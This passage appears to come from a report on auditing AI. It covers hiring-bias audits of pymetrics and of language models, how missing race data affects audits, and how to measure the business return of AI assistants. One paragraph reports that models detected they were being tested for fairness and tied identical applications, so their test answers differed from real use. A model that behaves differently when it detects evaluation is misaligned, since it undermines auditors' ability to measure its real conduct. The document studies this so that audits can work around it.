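To allow for the large number of tests, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, here to 5%. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k out of m with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. In a set of 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and about 0.0065 for the hundredth. The procedure finds the last p-value within its limit and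 accepts that result and all those ranked before it as findings.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction removes most of the Hispanic findings but leaves 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The comparison group is whichever group did best in each position, which exaggerates gaps a little, and the correction doesn't allow for this. But the same exaggeration affects the figures for white applicants, and very few positions disadvantaged them. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the Black and Asian results.

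These 82 positions, a tenth of those tested, drew 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's summary gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but it is the share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was 30.70%. The 82 positions accounted for so many applications because they were large, averaging nearly 490 from Black applicants. Tests are more likely to reach significance for large positions, so some smaller positions may have had similar gaps that went undetected.

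If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The two outside investigations of pymetrics are compatible because they checked different things. Wilson and colleagues checked whether the company's code enforced its rule on a reference group, and it did. Bommasani and colleagues checked what happened to applicants, which is much closer to what most people would understand by a bias audit. The company's later checks on real applicants evidently did not prevent every failure.

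Even so, the records don't show whether the disparities were justified. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the games predicted job performance, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well for the employers.

The same records showed a problem that impact ratios don't measure. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, only around 3% of these people would have been rejected every time. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, and results that one model rated poorly tended to be rated poorly by others. Some employers used the same model. The researchers could not say how many of the people rejected every time were weak candidates. But someone rejected by four employers may believe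 that all four considered the application, even though the same vendor's software rejected it each time.

### When applicants' race is missing

The pymetrics data had no race on record for 59.83% of applicants. Employers decided whether the company could ask, so much of this gap probably isn't due to applicants refusing to answer. pymetrics had told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. It had also compared its survey answers with those collected by four employers and found that the share of people who revealed their details was similar across groups. This is somewhat reassuring about applicants who received the survey, but it does not cover employers that did not allow it.

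Bommasani and colleagues think their results understate the problem. Their count of people affected must be too low, since some of the applicants with no recorded race were Black and applied to the 82 positions. It is less certain that the impact ratios understate the problem, because they could rise or fall if those applicants' race were known.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the tool selects 550. Only 400 applicants give their race. The tool selects 120 of the 200 known white applicants and 100 of the 200 known Black applicants, a ratio of 0.83, which passes. It also selects 330 of the 600 applicants whose race is unknown, of whom 300 are white and 300 are Black. The published ratio would be 0.83 whether those 330 were 210 white and 120 Black applicants or 150 white and 180 Black applicants. In the first case, the true selection rates are 66% for white applicants and 44% for Black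 applicants, a ratio of 0.67. In the second, Black applicants were selected at a slightly higher rate overall than white applicants.

New York requires only the number of applicants in the unknown category. In this audit, that number would tell a reader that the results might be wrong, but not by how much. A useful report would give the number for each job and explain whether the employer never asked or the applicants declined to answer. It would also give the selection rate of the unknown applicants. A rate far from that of the known applicants would be a warning sign, but a similar rate, such as the 55% for both groups in the example, proves little. The auditor should therefore also publish a range of ratios under stated assumptions about the unknown applicants, as in the two cases above.

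When an applicant's race is missing, some auditors estimate it from other details, such as names. This fills the gaps but adds errors that may be worse for some groups than others. Bommasani and colleagues, who had no names, used only what applicants had reported.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine items that every such audit should disclose. The main requirement is a baseline beside each published rate. Tomar ran audits on US census data that compared several ways of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the models changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. With every label available, rerunning the audit with a different random seed and sample changed it in 53.8%. Without the second figure, a reader would have blamed the missing labels for changes that were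 mostly due to ordinary variation between runs.

Tomar used the full labels to measure the gaps between groups, so the experiment does not show whether those measurements stay accurate when data is missing. Hiring auditors could test this by taking a job where nearly every applicant stated their race, hiding 60% of the answers, and seeing how often the audit's verdict changes. They should hide answers unevenly as well as at random, since people who decline to answer may differ from those who don't.

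### Paired tests of language models

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to judge a résumé. Researchers have adapted the old résumé experiments to test such models, with varying results.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a test of this kind using 6,006 real US job advertisements. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each advertisement, making 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

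GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model in the test, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. For comparison, a field experiment that sent more than 83,000 applications to large US companies found that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Two of those nine results would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. On sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women.

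A paired design can detect such small gaps because only the pairs with two different answers matter. GPT-3.5 gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, saying yes only to the white name in 953 of them and only to the Black name in 443. The difference, 510, is 2.12% of all the pairs. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired answers, squares that difference after subtracting 1 and divides by the number of split pairs:

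(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If names had no effect, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

A three-point gap in selection rates matters more when the employer is more selective. If the average selection rate is 50%, the two groups' rates are about 51.5% and 48.5%, an impact ratio of 0.94. If the average is 10%, the rates are 11.5% and 8.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.74.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They attached 40 names to each of 12 invented résumés and asked the models to rate candidates from 1 to 5, decide whether to shortlist them, and rank them in groups of four. They did the same with loan applications and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The gap in yes-or-no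 decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the average selection rate in hiring was 56%.

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a real disparity, so the researchers planted artificial disparities of known size in the patient rankings. The method reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. For hiring, they collected extra data and could rule out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black names, which is good evidence against a large effect under the conditions tested.

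*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that models disadvantaged women when estimating salaries from résumés. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 realistic résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. Male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

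However, the two versions differed in wording as well as name. Men's résumés used words such as "decisive", and women's used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same wording on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate for men in four of eight cases. In those four, these details accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap. Wording affected the estimates in all eight cases. A model that lowers its pay estimate for "empathetic" will do so for men who use the word too, but women will lose more if they use it more often.

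### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different models. GPT-5.6 Terra came several years after GPT-3.5, and companies have trained their newer models to avoid discrimination. Gao and colleagues interpret their findings as a reversal between generations. That may be right, but they tested only one older model.

The studies also tested models on different tasks. A model could select more women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them, so the results on interviews and pay don't conflict as directly as they seem to. An audit of a shortlisting tool should test shortlisting itself, because a result on salaries may not apply to it.

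Context can change the result for a single model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates then appeared. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which earlier studies had suggested could remove bias, did not remove these gaps. Keita and colleagues report that the gaps favoured Black and female candidates. At an average interview rate of 50%, a 12-point gap would give an impact ratio of 0.79.

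The instruction to be selective may partly explain the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, because a model that says yes to nearly everybody has little opportunity to show a preference. The company descriptions may also lead the model to reflect employers' public statements about diversity. Whatever the cause, an audit with a bare prompt can miss a bias that appears when the system is in use. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result doesn't rule out similar gaps.

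A model may also detect that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under names from four racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may show only that the models detected the copied text. Either way, such a test doesn't measure how a model ranks candidates who really differ. The researchers got usable rankings by giving the four candidates different qualifications and rotating the names among them. With this design, the models almost never mentioned unprompted that it looked like a fairness test.

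A flaw in a test can have as large an effect as the bias the test is meant to measure. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any difference between groups in that study. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first would have wrongly found bias against the others. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In one side experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black names, but the Black and white names had ended up on different applications. The effect disappeared when the names were compared on the same applications.

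### What a changed name can show

If two applications differ only in the name and the model repeatedly prefers one, the name caused the preference. Hiring records can't provide such direct evidence. But Keita and colleagues note that names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, and "Mrs." adds marital status. A model that marks down a distinctively Black name may do so because of the social class it associates with the name. The applicant loses the interview either way, so an auditor can report the disadvantage without knowing which association produced it.

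The signal may also be too weak, and a model that misses it will look unbiased. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether their models connected each name with the intended group. Keita and colleagues did check, using a sample of complete résumés that also mentioned memberships and languages. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%. When they failed, they usually answered that they couldn't tell. A finding of no bias against Native American applicants would therefore mean much less than the same finding for Black applicants.

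Hiring tools can disadvantage groups in many ways that don't depend on names. A tool might mark down a career break, a distant address or a less famous university, and some groups have more of these than others. Audits that use paired résumés, identical except for the name, miss these effects because they remove such differences by design. The pymetrics models are the extreme case. They scored how people played games and didn't use names, so an auditor who changed applicants' names would have found no gap in any of the 1,746 positions.

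### Choosing between records and paired tests

Records are better for finding out whether a tool in use puts some groups at a disadvantage. They reflect every cause of that disadvantage, including those the auditor hasn't thought of, and they describe real applicants. But the pymetrics records end in 2022, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that other vendors' tools may behave differently. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also point out that records of a tool's recommendations can show who ranked highly without showing who got an offer.

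Paired tests are better for finding out why a tool's results differ between groups. They are also quick enough to repeat whenever a vendor changes the model, and an employer can run one before the tool has judged any applicants. Their large samples can mislead, though. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests, but these covered only 12 basic profiles in each field, and repeating requests about the same profiles doesn't show how the models would treat others. Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements but gave the models little more about each job than the employer, title and location. All these experiments used the researchers' own prompts to test general-purpose models rather than commercial hiring products with their own instructions, filters and cut-offs.

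How auditors test a hiring system often depends on what they can access. Anyone with a modest budget can send résumés to a public language model. To test a vendor's finished product, auditors usually need the vendor's permission or have to send fake applications to real employers, which wastes recruiters' time. Getting records takes even more cooperation. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data or even from asking applicants about race. They want legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access.

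An auditor with access to both a hiring tool and its records should start with the records. Suppose they show that a résumé-screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 for Black applicants to one job. The auditor can take real applications for that job, change the names, and run them through the tool again. If the results stay the same, the auditor can change other details one at a time, such as the university, the postcode or a gap in employment. If removing the employment gap raises the ratio to 0.9, the auditor has found most of the cause and can ask the employer to show that a gap in employment predicts poor work in that job.

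## How to audit whether AI meets business goals

Suppose the lender also buys an AI assistant that drafts replies for its customer support team. An output audit could show that the drafts are accurate, and a bias audit could show that they serve different groups of customers equally well. Only an enterprise audit would show whether buying the assistant had still left the lender worse off.

### Setting a goal that an auditor can test

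The managers who bought the assistant wanted to make support "more productive", which is too vague to test. A testable goal has a measure, a baseline, a date and an owner. The lender has to write this goal down before switching the assistant on. For example, by the sixth month the assistant must save at least $3,000 a month after all its costs, compared with what support would have cost without it. The share of customers who write in twice about the same problem must not rise. The head of support is responsible for the result.

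The baseline is the team's performance before launch, which here is 10,000 tickets (customer requests) a month at an average of 12 minutes each. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises evaluators to plan for the baseline early, because an organisation can introduce software faster than it can collect data on the old way of working. Some uses of AI have no obvious baseline. If the assistant lets the team answer customers in Polish for the first time, there is no earlier handling time to compare against, so the auditor might use the price of a translation service instead.

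Without a set date for judging whether AI has met its goals, people can put off the decision indefinitely. ISACA (2026), an association for technology auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields about their organisations' return on AI. Only 22% said it had met or exceeded their expectations. Another 23% said it was too early to tell, and 22% didn't know. Many of these people may never see the accounts, so the poll is poor evidence of actual returns, but it suggests that many organisations have no agreed figure for them.

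### Four levels of result

Reports on AI projects often present heavy use of a tool, or time saved on one task, as if it were a business result.

| Level | Example from the support team | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool | 11 of the 13 staff open the assistant every day | Whether it helps them |
| Time saved on a task | A ticket takes 9 minutes instead of 12 | What they do with the time |
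| Output of the process | Customers' problems solved each month; time customers wait | Whether the improvement is worth its cost |
| Financial or public result | Total cost of support; customers who stay with the lender | Whether the assistant caused the change |

A gain at one level may not produce one at the next. Suppose the staff already resolve every ticket that comes in. Working faster can't increase that number, so they will have more time between tickets unless the lender gives them other work or employs fewer people. Customers may get answers sooner, but that may not be the benefit the lender paid for.

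Under the UK guidance, evaluators should write out a "theory of change", which is the whole chain from resources to long-term results, along with the assumptions behind each step. (In that guidance, "outputs" are whatever a programme delivers, which is broader than the outputs of an AI system.) The guidance also suggests holding a "pre-mortem", a meeting where people imagine that the project has failed and propose reasons. At the lender, someone in such a meeting might well have pointed out that the team had no backlog.

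The right level depends on what the organisation wanted. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* tells police forces to think of the benefits they want from AI, such as less time spent, fewer human errors or a better experience for victims, and to design the evaluation to measure them. If a force buys a tool to improve victims' experience, measuring minutes saved won't show whether the tool did that.

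### The support team's results

After the lender introduces the assistant, the average time per ticket falls from 12 minutes to 9. The 9 minutes don't include the 150 hours a month that staff spend checking the assistant's drafts and correcting its mistakes. Labour costs $30 an hour, and licences cost $6,000 a month.

To judge the assistant, the auditor has to estimate how long tickets would have taken in the same months without it, since nobody can observe that. The simplest estimate is the earlier average of 12 minutes. Another comes from the lender's second support team, which handles similar tickets without the assistant and whose average fell from 12 minutes to 11 over the same period. If the first team would have improved equally without the assistant, the assistant accounts for only two of the three minutes saved.

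| | Before and after | Allowing for the comparison team |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per ticket | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time saved on 10,000 tickets | 500 hours | 333 hours |
| Value at $30 an hour | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Licences | −$6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Checking and rework | −$4,500 | −$4,500 |
| Result per month | $4,500 gain | $500 loss |

The before-and-after figure meets the lender's goal of $3,000, but the other figure is a small loss. Both figures use the same records from the first team.

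Each minute saved per ticket is worth $5,000 a month, and the assistant costs $10,500 a month in licences and checking. It therefore has to save 2.1 minutes per ticket to break even and 2.7 minutes to meet the goal. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. The monthly result could then range from a $3,000 loss to a $2,000 gain. If the cost figures are right, the assistant probably missed its goal, but the auditor can't tell whether it loses money.

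### Before-and-after comparisons

A before-and-after comparison measures an AI tool's effect only if nothing else would have changed the result. In a support team, results could also change because staff gain experience, the product changes, or some months bring easier questions. Managers also tend to buy tools after a few bad months, and unusually bad figures often improve anyway.

A change in the mix of tickets can make an assistant look better or worse than it is. Suppose half the tickets are easy and take 6 minutes each, and half are hard and take 18. If a new help page removes half of the easy tickets, the average time rises from 12 minutes to 14, although nobody has slowed down. An assistant introduced that month would look harmful. The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing times separately for easy and hard tickets.

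A before-and-after comparison is sometimes enough. If the average ticket had taken about 12 minutes every month for two years and then dropped to 4 in the week the assistant arrived, few explanations other than the assistant would be plausible. If the average fell by only two or three minutes over half a year, the auditor would need a comparison group.

### Difference-in-differences

The calculation with the second team is called difference-in-differences:

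effect = (change in the team with the tool) − (change in the comparison team)

For the support team, this gives (9 − 12) − (11 − 12) = −2 minutes. The method assumes that both teams' times would have changed by the same amount without the tool, even if one team was faster to begin with. An auditor can check whether their times rose and fell together in the year before launch. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though something other than the tool could still have affected only one team after launch.

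When the teams start at different levels, the improvement credited to the assistant depends on whether the auditor compares minutes or percentages. Suppose the average fell from 12 minutes to 9 on the team with the assistant, and from 24 to 22 on a comparison team that handles harder tickets. In minutes, the comparison team improved by two, which leaves one minute for the assistant. As a percentage, it improved by a twelfth, which would have taken the first team from 12 minutes to 11 and leaves two minutes for the assistant. The auditor should choose the measure before seeing the data, or find a comparison team with a similar starting point.

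The UK Government wants evaluators to describe exactly what the comparison group was doing. This is difficult because people in a team "without AI" may be pasting tickets into a free chatbot. The comparison would then measure how much better the lender's assistant is than the free chatbot. That would help the lender decide whether to keep paying for licences, but it would understate how much AI helps the team.

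### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, people are chosen at random to get the tool. The groups with and without it will then be similar on average, including in ways nobody has measured, so an auditor can attribute a later difference to the tool with much more confidence. The UK Government recommends considering this method first, since an organisation can control access to software more easily than access to, say, a new road.

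Tossing a coin between two teams would be random but of little use, because any other difference between the teams would remain. The lender should randomise individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

people, where s is the standard deviation of individual averages. If staff differ with a standard deviation of 3 minutes and the true effect is 2 minutes, each group needs 36 people. The lender's two teams have only 13 each.

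Baseline data can reduce the required sample, because much of the variation comes from people who were already fast or slow. If each person's times before and after launch have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier figure reduces the sample by 64%, to 13 in each group. The lender has just enough people for this if it pools the two teams and assigns people to groups at random. That sample would still be far too small to distinguish a saving of 2.0 minutes from the 2.1 the lender needs to break even.

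Randomising tickets instead of people would give a far larger sample, but staff may learn good phrases from the assistant and use them on tickets they handle without it. They would then resolve the comparison tickets faster, and the trial would understate the assistant's effect. Randomising people has the same weakness if colleagues share what they learn.

If all staff already have access to the assistant, the lender can randomise encouragement to use it, for example by training a random half of them. Suppose 80% of the trained group and 40% of the others use the assistant, and the trained group is 0.8 minutes faster on average. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4, the difference in the share using it, gives an effect of 2 minutes for those who used the assistant because of the training. This assumes that the training made people faster only by getting them to use the assistant. If it also taught them to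 type faster, the calculation would overstate the assistant's effect.

### Staggered rollout

Managers who dislike withholding a tool may accept introducing it in stages. The teams still waiting for the tool serve as the comparison group, and drawing lots for the order makes the rollout a kind of randomised trial. If managers choose the order, the auditor must rely on the same assumption as in difference-in-differences. That assumption is doubtful if managers put their keenest teams first.

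A staggered rollout can mislead an auditor who uses teams that already have the tool as the comparison. Suppose the tool saves one minute per ticket in a team's first two months and two minutes after that. Team A gets it in January and team B in March. Between February and March, B's average time per ticket falls by a minute because it has just received the tool, and A's falls by a minute because its staff have got better at using it. Comparing the two would suggest that the tool has no effect. Only teams still waiting for the tool are a safe comparison, and none are left once the last team has it. An auditor can therefore learn little from a staggered rollout about effects that take a year to appear.

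### When no comparison group is available

If every team received the tool at once, the auditor may be able to match them with similar teams elsewhere, or combine several such teams into a composite whose results followed the same trend before launch. Matching assumes that the auditor has measured every difference that matters. For example, if people volunteered to use the tool, the auditor could match them with others of the same age and experience, but probably not with others equally interested in technology.

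When an organisation rebuilds a whole service and AI is only one part of the change, the UK Government suggests methods such as contribution analysis. Evaluators gather evidence from several sources on whether each step of the theory of change happened and consider what else could explain the outcome. This can help explain why a project worked, but it isn't designed to produce a precise figure, so the lender could not use it to check a saving of $3,000.

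### Staff surveys

The cheapest method is to ask staff how much time the tool saves them. This assumes they can work out how long a task would have taken without it and will answer honestly. They may remember a reply the assistant wrote in ten seconds more clearly than the fifteen minutes they spent correcting another one. They may also exaggerate the benefit if they like the tool, or play it down if they fear for their jobs.

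Surveys also miss people who don't reply. If 5 of the 13 staff respond and report saving an average of 65 minutes a day, the team average is only 25 minutes if the other eight saved nothing.

A survey is much better for finding out what the records don't contain, such as why two people never open the assistant or what staff do with the time they save. An auditor who has only a survey should report the results as staff opinion and not convert them into dollars.

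### Costs and benefits that the calculation can miss

Checking and rework cost the support team $4,500 a month, but audits can easily leave them out because staff often don't record this work. An auditor can also count the work twice, by subtracting another 150 hours when staff already check the drafts during the 9 minutes. Without the double count, the monthly result would be a gain of $4,000, which meets the goal. The audit should count only the work added by the assistant, since people corrected each other's mistakes before it was introduced.

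The lender also has to pay for integration, which means connecting the assistant to its other systems, and for staff training. If these cost $24,000 in total and the lender spreads that over two years, the loss grows from $500 a month to $1,500. The auditor should include this cost when judging whether the purchase met its goal, but a manager deciding whether to renew the licences should ignore it because the lender can't get the money back.

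Errors take up customers' time as well as the lender's. If 100 customers each spend half an hour sorting out a wrong answer, they lose 50 hours that the lender's accounts don't show. Wrong answers can even lower the average time per ticket, because a customer who writes in again creates a second ticket, which may be quick. Time per problem is therefore a better measure. If each ticket takes 9 minutes and one problem in ten needs a second ticket, the average problem takes 9.9 minutes.

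The largest omission may be whether the lender uses the time it saves. After checking and rework, the team saves 183 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job of 160 hours. If the lender employs one person fewer, it saves $4,800 in wages but spends $6,000 on licences, a loss of $1,200. If it keeps everyone and has no other work for them, wages stay the same and it loses the full $6,000. An auditor should find out whether and how the lender used the saved hours before giving them a value.

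Calculations can leave out benefits too. Quicker answers might persuade some customers to stay, and staff with less tedious work might be less likely to leave. If the lender expects such benefits, it should include them in the original goal.

An average can also hide a benefit to some staff. Suppose the assistant saves the five newest people 4 minutes per ticket and the other eight only 0.75 minutes, which still averages 2 minutes. If everyone handles the same number of tickets and needs the same amount of checking, giving licences only to the five would turn the $500 loss into a gain of about $3,650. The UK Government asks evaluators to design studies that can detect such differences. With only five people, the pattern could easily be chance, so the lender should test it again before relying on it.

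The vendor may change the assistant halfway through the study, so the UK guidance tells evaluators to state which model the organisation used and how, and to repeat the evaluation if the system or its setting changes a lot. The guidance recommends quick checks during early testing and a fuller evaluation after the complete rollout. A pilot may not predict later results well, especially if the first users were volunteers with plenty of support.

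### Certificates for AI management

Some organisations have auditors certify how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that do these audits and issue the certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that this certification market is new, so specific criteria are needed for the competence of certifiers' staff.

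A certification auditor might check whether the lender assessed the assistant's risks, decided who was responsible for it and followed its own procedure for approving changes. The lender could do all of this properly and still lose $500 a month. It could also make money from a tool it manages badly, at least until something goes wrong. A certificate is evidence about how the lender runs its AI, which a customer worried about carelessness may reasonably value. The board can't use it to decide whether the assistant was worth buying.

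### Performance audits in the public sector

National audit offices already do something close to an enterprise audit when they examine government programmes. *Performance Audit Principles* (2019), a standard from their international organisation, INTOSAI, says that a performance audit examines economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Economy means getting resources of suitable quality at low cost, efficiency means getting the most from those resources, and effectiveness means achieving the intended results.

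Suppose a tax office buys the same assistant. To judge economy, the auditor would ask whether the office could have bought a suitable tool for less than $6,000 a month. To judge efficiency, the auditor could count the tickets resolved per hour of staff time, including time spent checking. To judge effectiveness, the auditor might look at whether more taxpayers received the right answer and filed a correct return. A cheap assistant that quickly gave people wrong answers could do well on economy and efficiency but badly on effectiveness.

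A public auditor has more reason than a private company to count the hours citizens spend dealing with mistakes. INTOSAI allows performance audits to cover the effects of government activity on businesses, citizens and society. The lender could leave its customers' lost time out of its goal, and an enterprise auditor applying that goal would leave it out too.

The two kinds of audit also differ in who chooses the criteria. An enterprise auditor uses the goal the organisation set for itself. Under INTOSAI's principles, public auditors discuss the criteria with the body they audit but are responsible for the final choice. They can draw on laws, good practice or what would be possible under better conditions, but they don't question the legislature's intentions. They also don't normally have to give one overall opinion, which makes sense for a programme that achieved only some of its aims.

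INTOSAI accepts that in complex audits the auditor can't always set the criteria in advance. This is realistic, because an audit office may start its audit years after ministers announced a vague aim. But it lets the auditor choose a standard after seeing the results. The auditor can reduce this risk by taking the criteria from documents written before the AI system was launched, such as the budget request, and by explaining the choice in the report.

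INTOSAI also describes a "system-oriented" approach, which examines whether management systems work properly. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 resembles this approach, while an enterprise audit is closer to its "result-oriented" approach.

### Guidance for internal auditors

Many large organisations have internal auditors, who report to the board on risks and controls. Their main professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), issued its current AI auditing framework in September 2024. The Portuguese edition, *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), recommends that an organisation set specific, measurable and time-based goals for AI so that it doesn't adopt tools without a clear reason. The organisation should also make an executive responsible, choose measures of success for each project and report the results to the board. Finance staff should track costs and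 the return on investment.

These are most of the things a testable goal needs. But the framework's checklist mainly confirms that somebody measures the return, and is little help in judging whether the figure is right. If the head of support reported a gain of $4,500 to the board every month, that would satisfy those checklist items.

The IIA is also inconsistent about how much confidence such an audit can give. In its online summary, IIA (2024), it stresses "reasonable assurance", the stronger level in accountants' terms. But in the framework itself, it says internal auditors will probably manage only limited assurance, because AI is complex and changes quickly. For business results, a missing comparison group is often a bigger obstacle than the complexity of the AI. The lender's auditor can compare the two teams' handling times without understanding how the assistant writes a reply.

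An earlier version of the framework gave business value more prominence. At the time, the IIA described the internal auditor's role as helping an organisation understand how AI would affect its ability to create value, and "Measuring Performance" was one of the framework's seven elements. The IIA's newer *AI Framework Support Tools* are four questionnaires about audit coverage, board oversight, risk and controls, and none is about business results. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) listed them as a recent addition in August 2026.

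ISACA's guidance has a similar gap. *Six Reasons to Leverage COBIT for AI Systems Governance* promotes COBIT, ISACA's framework for managing technology, as a way to give each AI project quantifiable business goals and a clear owner. ISACA's exam guide for an AI auditing qualification lists 23 tasks, which include evaluating how an organisation reports its performance measures, whether it has decided who owns AI-related decisions, and whether its models fit its business objectives. One task covers advising on AI's impact on the organisation, but none mentions estimating what would have happened without AI.

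An internal auditor can fill this gap by borrowing from the evaluators' guidance. At the lender, the auditor could use the IIA's checklist to confirm that the assistant has a goal, an owner and a reported result. The auditor could then ask the head of support for the second team's handling times over the same months, and for the time sheets behind the 150 hours of checking.

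## What measurements of business results have found

Companies rarely publish audits of whether an AI tool paid off. They have little reason to tell investors about a loss, and may not want competitors to learn how they achieved a gain. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from researchers' trials, government evaluations and surveys. These use the same methods as an enterprise audit, but few of them measure the financial effect.

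### A randomised trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomised trials that used people's real work. The researchers ran the trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed tasks they needed to do on large public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

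In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The programmers reported their own times. They were fairly good at judging how long a task would take, but they misjudged the difference AI made, which is what staff are asked to estimate in a survey about time savings.

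The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it did poorly in their large codebases. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. The trial had only 16 people, too few to show how much each cause contributed. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, but on made-up tasks. In the experiment with the largest effect, people wrote a very basic web server, which required no knowledge of an existing project.

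### Why the follow-up trial went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

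METR calls these results an unreliable signal and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

Holding back tasks can distort the result a lot. Suppose ten tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 23%, but if programmers hold back those four, the trial measures 5%. An outside reanalysis, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), suggests that something like this happened. It estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to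 shorten substantially.

Some programmers also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent did it. An organisation that wants a reliable comparison should probably run one before its staff depend on the tool.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. The company therefore had the measure, baseline and date that an enterprise audit requires.

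*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

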